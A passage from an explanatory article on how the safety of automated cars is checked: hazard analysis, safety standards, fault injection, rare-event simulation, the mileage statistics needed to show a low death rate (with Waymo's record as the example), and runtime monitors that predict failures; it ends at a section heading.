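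Neural networks are also difficult to analyse with STPA because the mistake behind a failure may have been made months before the car was on the road. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. An analyst using such a model can find that the network does not report a stopped car without finding out why. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the data, training the network and evaluating it. Their example is an emergency brake that learns by trial and error. A developer might write an incomplete reward function for it, so that the system never learns one of its goals. They also examine the network's layers. For example, a layer that scans the image in steps that are too large can lose detail, which matters for a distant car that fills only a small part of the picture.

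Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, judge it more effective than plain STPA. They compared it with an earlier analysis of emergency braking from *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (2021) and rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and plain STPA "partial", but they also rated DeepSTPA as costlier and harder. A method with more boxes in its diagram will naturally list more possible problems, and an entry such as "wrong hyperparameter setting" doesn't identify which setting is wrong.

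### What the standards ask for

The main safety standards cover different causes of the car's failure to brake. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, better known as ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a damaged chip that corrupts the network's output. Companies have to assess how severe each hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it, then take stricter precautions against the worse hazards. The standard does not address nominal performance, so it does not cover a network that runs exactly as its developers built it but misses the unlit car. The published edition dates from 2018. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition's Part 8, which covers supporting processes.

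*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers unreasonable risk from a poor specification or insufficient performance, which ISO 26262 leaves out. It therefore applies both to the network that misses unlit cars and to the decision to make the radar ignore stationary objects. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not "feature abuse", ISO's term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Reading messages while the car steers could count as either. The 2022 edition is current, and a revision has been at the working-draft stage since July 2026.

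Companies that use AI in a car can also use ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies" in AI components, and includes requirements for choosing an architecture and handling data. For the unlit car, a company would have to consider whether its training data contained enough stopped vehicles at night. The document describes properties that can support a safety argument, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a "publicly available specification" rather than a full international standard, and ISO changed its status to "to be revised" in February 2026.

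UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it is relevant to driverless taxis but not to partial automation. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the standard requires a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The third edition, from March 2023, is the latest and added autonomous lorries. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a safety case for a single learned component, used in emergency braking for pedestrians. A safety case at least makes the company write down why it believes that its fault tree includes the right causes of failure and that its test data includes the right situations, such as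 those with stopped cars.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection replaces some of this reasoning with experiments. Engineers deliberately corrupt part of the software or hardware, usually in simulation, and check whether the car still drives safely. Choosing what to corrupt is difficult because most faults have no visible effect. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* with DriveFI, which they tested on driving software from NVIDIA and the Chinese company Baidu. Both systems have changed since, but the method is still a clear example of how to search for dangerous faults.

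DriveFI needs a measure of danger that a computer can calculate at every moment. Jha and colleagues use the "safety potential"

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. In one of their examples, another vehicle cuts in on a motorway and reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, δ becomes negative, and even full braking can't prevent a crash. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have done nothing.

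The method also uses a causal model, a Bayesian network that links the car's picture of its surroundings, its measured motion and its steering, throttle and brake commands. The links follow the flow of data through the software and connect three successive moments. Jha and colleagues trained the model on simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults. To predict what a fault would do, the program sets one variable to a false value and cuts the links from that variable's usual causes, but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For instance, it can set the throttle to its maximum without inferring that the road was clear, as it normally would from a high throttle. The program then estimates the car's speed and direction a moment later and calculates the new stopping distance. It selects the fault if δ is positive without the fault but zero or negative with it.

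There were 41 kinds of fault, such as deleting an obstacle or setting the brake command to zero. Each could happen in any of the 2,400 frames of a simulated drive, which gives 98,400 candidates per drive. Simulating one candidate takes nine minutes, so testing them all would take 615 days. Jha and colleagues applied the method to three such drives with Baidu's software, a total of 295,200 candidates. The causal model selected 561 of them in less than four hours. When these were simulated, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. About 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. All 460 faults fell in just 68 of the 7,200 frames, for example when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One drive had no such frames, because nobody else was in the car's path.

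For comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks found no hazards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random experiments also covered other kinds of fault. At least 460 of the 295,200 candidates are hazardous, so 5,000 random draws from that list should find about eight. In 2,400 of the random runs, the team flipped bits in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's software. About 1.9% of these changed the steering, throttle or brake commands, and the car recovered every time, partly because new sensor data soon replaced the bad values. The random experiments are good evidence that brief hardware faults are rarely dangerous, but weaker evidence of how much better the causal model is than random injection at finding hazards.

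Jha and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 3,690 times by dividing 615 days by four hours. The 615 days are for one drive, but the four hours are for three and exclude the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. Counting all three drives and all the computing time, the speed-up is about 760 times, which is still very large. More importantly, nobody simulated most of the 294,639 candidate faults that the model rejected, so the number of hazards it missed is unknown.

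More recently, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, studied hardware faults in two lane-keeping functions. They first injected faults into the perception neural network alone to find its most vulnerable layers, then injected faults into only those layers while the whole car drove in simulation. The nine test scenarios covered a straight road, a winding road and a road with an obstacle, each in daylight, at night and in rain. Targeting the vulnerable layers took up to 43.2 times less computing than testing every fault. The team also ran the exhaustive version, so they could check what the shortcut had missed. This makes their method better tested than DriveFI, although its speed-up is smaller.

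The two projects mostly deal with temporary faults, such as a flipped bit in a chip, whereas a network that never learned to recognise unlit cars has a permanent fault. Deleting the stopped car from the software's map for one frame imitates that fault's effect poorly, since the real network may miss the car for three seconds. DriveFI can imitate it more closely by corrupting 10 to 100 frames in a row. In one such test, holding the throttle at its maximum for 30 frames caused a hazard because the car had no time left to brake.

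### Estimating very rare failures

Fault injection shows which failures are possible, but not how often they will happen. Ordinary simulation is a slow way to estimate their frequency. If a car fails in one of every 250,000 encounters with a stopped car, 10,000 simulated encounters will usually contain no failures.

Importance sampling gets around this by making dangerous conditions common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Each simulated failure gets a weight

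w = probability of these conditions in real traffic / probability in the simulation

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose that one stopped car in 1,000 is unlit, that one encounter in 100 involves glare from a wet road, and that these are independent. Both then occur together in one encounter in 100,000. The engineers don't know it yet, but the car fails in 40% of such cases and never otherwise, so the true failure rate is 4 × 10⁻⁶. They set the simulator to make half the cars unlit and to add glare half the time. In 10,000 runs, about 2,500 will have both and about 1,000 will end in failure. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.25 = 0.00004, and the estimate is

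1,000 × 0.00004 / 10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶

This is the right answer, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need some 280 million runs for the same precision.

The 3% covers only random sampling error. If one stopped car in 100 is really unlit, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. Nor will they reveal an error in the assumption of independence, which is doubtful here because cars may well break down more often in bad weather. If the automated car also fails to brake for overturned lorries, and the simulator has none, the estimate leaves out these failures.

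Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely way for the car to fail. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and earns a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for using improbable disturbances. In effect, it looks for the sequence that ends in a crash with the highest value of

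log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. For instance, the car might hit the stopped vehicle if the network loses it for three steps in a row, at odds of 1 in 1,000 each time. It might also hit it after ten slightly wrong distance readings in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The first sequence has a probability of one in a billion and the second of about one in ten million, so the program prefers the second, even though every single reading in it looks harmless. Engineers get a specific weakness to fix. They don't get a failure rate, because there may be thousands of other sequences that also end in a crash.

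Importance sampling becomes unstable in long drives because the weights for each step multiply. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of about 80 million, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) addressed this by training the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, only at critical moments. They drive normally the rest of the time, so few steps change the total weight. Feng and colleagues removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the program learned only from the critical ones, and reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, so that its actual brakes and steering had to respond to the simulated traffic.

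Searching for faults by simulation still takes a lot of computation. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, looked for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of driving scenario and network behaviour. The number of combinations is vast, and each one needs a computationally demanding simulation. The same test can also end differently, because some simulators cannot fully control details such as a pedestrian's path. Sharifi therefore treated the boundary as probabilistic, and evolved the scenarios and network behaviours as two separate populations, keeping those that worked best together. This method outperformed a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves complete combinations.

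### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

Critics object that a simulator can only reveal failures that its builders allowed for. If every bus in the simulator is rigid, running more simulations will not show that the car misjudges articulated buses, the error that Cruise said caused its 2023 bus crash.

Fault injection partly answers the objection, because engineers can simulate an error without knowing its cause. They could shift the software's estimate of where the bus ahead ends four metres too far forward, and find that the car brakes too late. Such a test could have exposed the danger without anyone thinking of articulated buses. It would not have shown how often the error occurs, because that depends on causes nobody had thought of. So the objection is much stronger against failure rates estimated in a simulator than against lists of dangerous errors.

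Automated searches can also find combinations that their builders did not plan. Jha and colleagues found that Baidu's software tended to follow the vehicle in front when lane markings disappeared, so losing the markings was dangerous mainly in bends with no vehicle ahead. Nobody had to suggest this combination, but a search can only combine what is already in the simulator, which here included bends, lane markings and other vehicles.

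Comparisons with real failures are scarce. Jha and colleagues report that DriveFI can recreate situations like a fatal Tesla crash, in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another that the Tesla recognised too late. This shows that the method can represent a real failure, but they already knew about the crash, so it doesn't show that the method would have predicted it. Hegde and colleagues repeated simulated faults with real computing hardware connected to the simulation. The results matched closely, which supports their model of the hardware, but the road was still virtual. They also say that widely used simulators oversimplify how vehicles move, including CARLA, one of the two simulators in the DriveFI study.

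Learned simulators may be more realistic. Engineers train a model on recorded drives and have it generate new camera images or traffic, so they don't have to write rules for how headlights reflect off a wet road. The model can also reproduce details that no programmer would think to include. But the recordings contain few of the rare events that matter most, and if the driving software learned from the same recordings, both may fail on the same events. A simulator trained on very few unlit cars may draw them badly, or give them faint tail lights because nearly every other car has them. The driving software would then pass the test by detecting lights that a real unlit car would not have.

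Testing end-to-end driving models, which use one network from sensors to steering, depends even more on realistic images. In the systems in the DriveFI study, engineers can delete an obstacle from the software's list without changing the camera image. An end-to-end model may have no such list, so engineers have to either generate a convincing image of the unlit car or corrupt the network's internal values directly, as Hegde and colleagues do with their perception network. Corrupting internal values can show that one layer is more fragile than another, but it's hard to say which real road situation, if any, would produce the same corruption.

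## Estimating failure rates from miles driven

A failure rate estimated in a simulator is only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about traffic. Companies can avoid those assumptions by driving cars on real roads and counting what goes wrong, but deaths are so rare that measuring their rate this way takes an enormous number of miles. Statisticians call whichever event they count a "failure", so a death counts as one even if the automated car did nothing wrong.

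### Driving without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or a probability p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

Suppose a car's true rate is exactly p and every mile carries the same risk, whatever happened in the miles before. The car gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence c that a car is no worse than p, the test has to be so long that a car at p would get through it without a death with a probability of only 1 − c:

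(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 275 million miles. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same result. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components, n is 64 million miles, and at 99% it is 422 million. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

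Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance.

The 95% means that a car with the human death rate would pass only 5% of the time, not that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe. Suppose companies submit 100 designs, 90 with a death rate just above the human average and 10 that never kill anyone. Four or five of the bad designs would pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so nearly a third of the designs that passed would be bad. Whether to believe a good result therefore depends partly on how likely the design seemed to be safe before the test.

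### Allowing for deaths

If deaths do occur, the calculation has to add up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one observed. A car at the human rate causes λ = np deaths on average in n miles. It causes none with probability e^(−λ) and exactly one with probability λe^(−λ). A test that allows one death therefore has to satisfy

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05

which gives λ ≈ 4.74 and n ≈ 435 million miles. One death thus adds 160 million miles to the requirement. With two deaths it is 578 million, and with three it is 711 million.

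The company has to decide in advance how many deaths the test allows. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after one death, a car with the same death rate as human drivers has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Kalra and Paddock also give much larger figures for harder questions. Estimating a death rate near the human average to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. If a car is in fact 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it is safer takes 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

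These billions of miles come from assuming that the car is only slightly safer than human drivers. A car with one-fifth of the human death rate has an 87% chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allows up to two deaths. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody can "drive their way to safety" was reasonable for the fleets of 2016, but it is weaker for a fleet of thousands of cars that are much safer than human drivers.

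### When the target is extremely low

Some reliability targets are too high for any fleet to demonstrate by driving. Some systems need to be so reliable that testing alone would take infeasibly long to give enough confidence in them, even if no failures occurred. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini call this "ultra-high reliability". They made the general argument in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, summarises it.

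For example, the strictest class in ISO 26262 limits failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the shortcut above, showing this at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a hundred cars running day and night. Similarly, showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

A record without deaths also supports only modest predictions. Suppose someone initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then observes n miles without a death. The probability of no deaths in the next m miles is n / (n + m). After 275 million miles without a death, the chance of driving another 275 million without one is therefore 50%.

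Under this argument, engineers can still use evidence from other sources, such as design checks and simulation. But weak evidence cannot make up for billions of miles that have not been driven, so how engineers combine it with the driving record matters.

### Conservative Bayesian Inference

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a "prior", a probability distribution over the car's possible death rates, and updates it with the driving record to get a "posterior". A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of rates, but few people have grounds for such detailed beliefs. Statisticians often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. When the record contains few or no deaths, the details of that curve can determine the answer, which may be too optimistic.

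Zhao and colleagues avoid this with Conservative Bayesian Inference, which asks only for beliefs that the assessor can defend. In their main example there are two. One is that the death rate X meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ. The other is that X cannot be below some tiny value p_l, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. In symbols,

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

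Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that X is at most the required bound p, so any other prior that fits would give at least as much confidence.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that this worst-case prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a rate x₁, somewhere between p_l and ε, and probability 1 − θ on a rate x₃ at the bound or above it. After k deaths in n miles, the confidence is at least

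x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏθ / [x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏθ + x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − θ)]

as long as p is higher than ε. The proof first shows that three points can replace any prior without changing the result: one that meets the goal, one between the goal and the bound, and one beyond the bound. Moving the middle point's probability beyond the bound always lowers the confidence, which leaves two points. The last step is to move these to wherever they do the most damage.

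Without any deaths, the worst positions are easy to find. The acceptable rate is as high as the goal allows, x₁ = ε, which makes a clean record slightly less likely. The unacceptable rate is practically at the bound, x₃ = p, because a car that is only just too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. Solving for the mileage gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as the bound and a goal 100 times better, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 95% confidence, the formula gives these results:

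| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 476 million |

In the 0.9 row, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car. A car at the goal has a 99% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. A record without deaths is therefore 2.1 times as likely from the safe car, which raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The 0.5 row nearly matches the RAND result only by coincidence, because the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

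An assessor with these beliefs can never use a clean record to support a bound stricter than the goal. Neither belief covers how likely the car is to beat the goal, so the worst-case prior assumes that it doesn't.

A single death raises the required mileage far more here than in the RAND calculation. With θ = 0.9 and Zhao and colleagues' value of 10⁻¹⁵ for p_l, the requirement rises from 69 million to about 1.56 billion miles. The worst-case prior now puts the safe car's fatality rate at 10⁻¹⁵, which makes even one death almost impossible, so a death counts as strong evidence that the car is dangerous. If the assessor could justify believing that a car that meets the goal has exactly the goal rate, 496 million miles would be enough. A company that blames a death on bad luck would therefore have to argue about the value of p_l, which doesn't affect the requirement if nobody has died.

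Zhao and colleagues' comparison with classical methods includes an odd figure of 243 million miles with one death, which is fewer miles than the classical requirement with no deaths. The figure matches the result of a formula that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than 30 events. The exact calculation gives 435 million miles.

The weak point of the method is θ, because an assessor needs good reasons, before the road test, to be 90% confident that the car meets a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one death in about 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check it with conventional methods. The assessor could also look at how often similar systems that passed similar checks proved sound. But a subsystem that stops the car does not help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian.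 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. Their method makes good use of prior evidence but cannot supply it, so the figure of 69 million miles is useful only to an assessor who already has that evidence.

### Updates and new cities

All these calculations assume that the death rate stays constant. Strigini, in a mailing list reply quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended RAND's conclusion but noted that its argument assumes the car and the way it is used don't change. Both change when a fleet's owner updates the software and moves into new cities.

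Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles with one version of its software and then 75 million with the current one, all without a death. The total reaches RAND's 275 million, but on their own, the 75 million miles with the current version show only that its rate is below about 4 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human average.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to new software versions by adding φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has just completed its 69 million miles, with θ = 0.9. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. The same figures apply if the software stays the same and the fleet moves to another city.

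The last figure is surprising because 170 million miles is more than the old version originally needed. The assessor had strong reasons to believe that the old version met the goal, but has only a fairly weak belief that the new one is no worse. More driving with the old version eventually makes it even harder to show that the new version meets the goal. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which is little evidence about the new version if the two differ.

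Insurers have the same problem when they set a price for a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Jang's model estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of its own record and the combined record of all four. A city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so a city's own record of deaths would deserve even less weight. Jang also treats every software release as a sudden change in risk, unlike the gradual changes in a population of human drivers.

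### Miles that are not separate tests

The formulas also treat every mile as an independent test. This is doubtful, because cars that run the same software share its faults and often drive on the same streets.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about whether failures in different miles are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure in one mile leads to another in the next. If this probability is 1, the miles either all go well or all go badly, so a million good miles provide no more evidence of reliability than one. Such doubt may arise because the routes were unusually easy or because nobody noticed some of the failures.

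With θ = 0.9 and the same goal and bound as before, even a 1% prior probability that a car at the human death rate has such all-or-nothing miles raises the requirement from 69 million to about 82 million miles. A 4% probability raises it to about 206 million. At 5%, no amount of driving without a death can give 95% confidence, because such driving never rules out the all-or-nothing case.

Salako and Zhao found that a very long clean record can lower confidence in a car's safety, because if the outcomes of its miles were independent, the car should eventually have had a death. With a 1% doubt about independence, confidence would fall back below 95% only after about 14 billion miles, so this is mostly a theoretical concern for deaths. An isolated failure among many good miles can help confidence in the long run, because it shows that the miles do not all have the same outcome. But Salako and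 Zhao also found that each additional failure greatly increases the mileage needed.

### Falling disengagement counts

Because deaths are so rare, some forecasts use disengagements, which are more common. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the driver takes it, and companies that test with a safety driver have to report them. Disengagements per mile have tended to fall as companies drive more. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applied software reliability growth models, which extrapolate a falling failure rate, to 51 months of Waymo's reports. The researchers corrected the forecasts using the models' earlier errors and found them useful for planning tests, but warned against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety.

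The number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a trusting one may fail to take over when something is. Suppose that a car meets 100 dangerous situations per million miles in each of two years. In the first year, per million miles, the driver takes over in 90 of them and another 200 times unnecessarily, for a total of 290 disengagements. By the second year the driver has come to trust the car, and takes over in only 60 of the dangerous situations and 40 times unnecessarily. Disengagements have fallen by about two-thirds, to 100, but dangerous situations without a takeover have risen from 10 to 40. Publishing the count can make this problem worse, because a company can lower it by telling its drivers to intervene less.

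Even with perfect drivers, the trend would be unreliable. The average can fall even if some updates make the system less safe, and the latest update matters most for safety. Suppose an update raises a driverless fleet's death rate from 0.2 to 1 per 100 million miles. If the fleet drives 200 million miles a year, it would go six months on average before the first death under the new version. Until then, a model fitted to the earlier record would still forecast improvement.

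Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead remove the unnecessary takeovers from these reports, add the dangerous situations that the driver missed, and use the result as part of the prior evidence. Researchers would also have to check whether forecasts that claim 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, which they have rarely done at such high confidence levels. Disengagement counts provide little evidence about how driverless taxis behave once the safety driver has left.

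### Waymo's mileage

Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare with these thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported that it passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Waymo's safety page lists a total of 271.3 million miles by the end of June. The total had passed 300 million by late October, according to Alphabet's chief executive, cited in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, which is roughly nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet.

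Tesla's total is much larger, with Asianet Newsable reporting in February that owners had driven more than 8 billion miles using its Full Self-Driving system. But the system is only partially automated, and supervising drivers may have prevented many crashes. The safety record over those miles therefore reflects the car and driver together, and cannot show how safe the car would be alone.

For Waymo, the result depends on the number of deaths. If the total is exactly 300 million miles, the classical calculation gives:

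| Deaths in 300 million miles | Confidence that the rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles | Upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 41% | 2.6 |

A record without deaths would therefore narrowly pass RAND's test. It would also meet the Bayesian requirement if the assessor started with 90% or 50% confidence that the goal was met, but not with 10%.

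At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to tucson.com's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. On that description, the Waymo was not to blame, but the national average counts deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would make the comparison too favourable to Waymo. Counting it in full overstates Waymo's rate, because three vehicles were involved and this calculation divides the death by Waymo's miles alone, whereas the national average divides each death by the miles of all vehicles.

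Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and its measured rate of crashes in this combined category is far below that of human drivers. This is encouraging, since many crashes that seriously injure someone could have killed them. But a rare fault that causes only very severe crashes could go unnoticed in the combined figure.

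The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it covers every kind of road, while Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets in five urban areas without much snow. The average also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and if it halved, automated cars would need to drive twice as many miles to show that they match it.

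Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. A crash cannot kill anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person at risk. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that there is a similar reduction in airbag-deployment crashes, which are counted whether or not the car has passengers.

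The total also combines cities and software versions. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of the 271 million miles and Atlanta for fewer than 9 million. Even with no deaths, Atlanta's miles could show only that its death rate is below about 35 per 100 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in more than 10 cities, so its safety figures leave out several. Waymo combines its software releases because separating them would make the results less certain. This is sensible for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but the average cannot show whether the latest release is worse, and some problems have recurred after Waymo's software fixes.

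Waymo also has evidence about deaths that does not depend on miles driven. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of those drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. An assessor could use this result to support some prior confidence in the software. But the study began with crashes that humans had caused, so it could not include deaths that only a software fault would cause.

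If one death counts against Waymo and no others occur, the fleet will reach the 435 million miles required for RAND's test around spring 2027. Each further death would add about 140 million miles to the requirement, or more than eight months of driving at the current pace.

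## Predicting failures while the vehicle is driving

Engineers add a monitor to warn when a car is about to misread the road, which cannot be predicted from a fleet's death rate. The monitor is a separate program that watches the driving software and raises an alarm when a failure looks likely within seconds. Koopman and Wagner proposed this arrangement in 2016, in which one part of the system drives and another checks the driving.

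A monitor's detection rate is the share of failures it catches in advance, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments that trigger an alarm. Its precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a failure. Precision depends heavily on how common failures are, so a monitor with high precision in a test full of failures can still give mostly false alarms on ordinary roads, where failures are rare.

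Researchers tested the four basic methods between 2020 and 2024, mostly on small networks that controlled only steering, in simple simulators. Those results are now dated, but newer monitors still use many of the same ideas.

### Unfamiliar images

SelfOracle, from 2020, looks for camera images unlike those in the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder learns only from normal driving, so it should rebuild a sunny road well and a snowy one badly. For an image with n pixel values, the reconstruction error is

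e = (1/n) Σ (original value − rebuilt value)²

In *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the errors from normal driving, because very large errors are too rare to count directly. They used the curve to set the alarm threshold at a level that only 5% of normal driving should exceed.

The team trained autoencoders on 124,638 images, then ran three driving networks on three simulated tracks in conditions such as rain, snow, fog and darkness. The best autoencoder predicted 589 of 765 failures (77%), with a false-alarm rate of 11%. A stricter threshold, meant to limit the false-alarm rate to 1%, gave a rate of 5% and predicted 59% of failures. On average, the monitor could predict a failure up to about six seconds ahead. False alarms exceeded their targets because the team set the thresholds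 using data from sunny weather, while the test included bad weather that the driving networks could handle.

An unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous, and a network can fail on a familiar road. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested SelfOracle on deliberately flawed driving networks in sunny weather. SelfOracle caught only 57% of these networks' failures, compared with 95% of failures in extreme weather.

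### Uncertainty in the driving network

Grewal and colleagues' own monitors measured how uncertain the driving network was. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times on the same image, switching off random parts each time, and checks how much the steering angle varies. The other, a deep ensemble, compares the outputs of several copies of the network that started training from different random values.

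Suppose five copies propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. The average is 2 degrees and the variance is 0.4. At the next bend they propose −8, 1, 2, 6 and 9 degrees. The average is still 2, so the car would steer as before, but the variance is 33 and the monitor raises an alarm.

The test data contained 265 failures, some in bad weather and some from flawed networks. These are the results averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

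| Monitor | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 repetitions | 92% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |

When the largest ensemble predicted failures three seconds ahead, its detection rate fell to 84% and its precision to 89%. Five networks needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image, so computing time is not a major obstacle for networks this small. The precision figures are higher than they would be on typical drives because the researchers chose drives with many failures.

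In a car with separate perception and planning software, the perception software also has to pass its uncertainty to the planner. A planner that receives only a pedestrian's most likely position cannot tell how reliable that estimate is. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated drone that passed this uncertainty from perception to control. On the easier tracks, it flew through an average of 19.8 gates, compared with 17.7 for a version that captured less of the uncertainty. But the first drone's uncertainty estimates were less accurate, so they would not necessarily be better for predicting its failures.

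### Past disengagements

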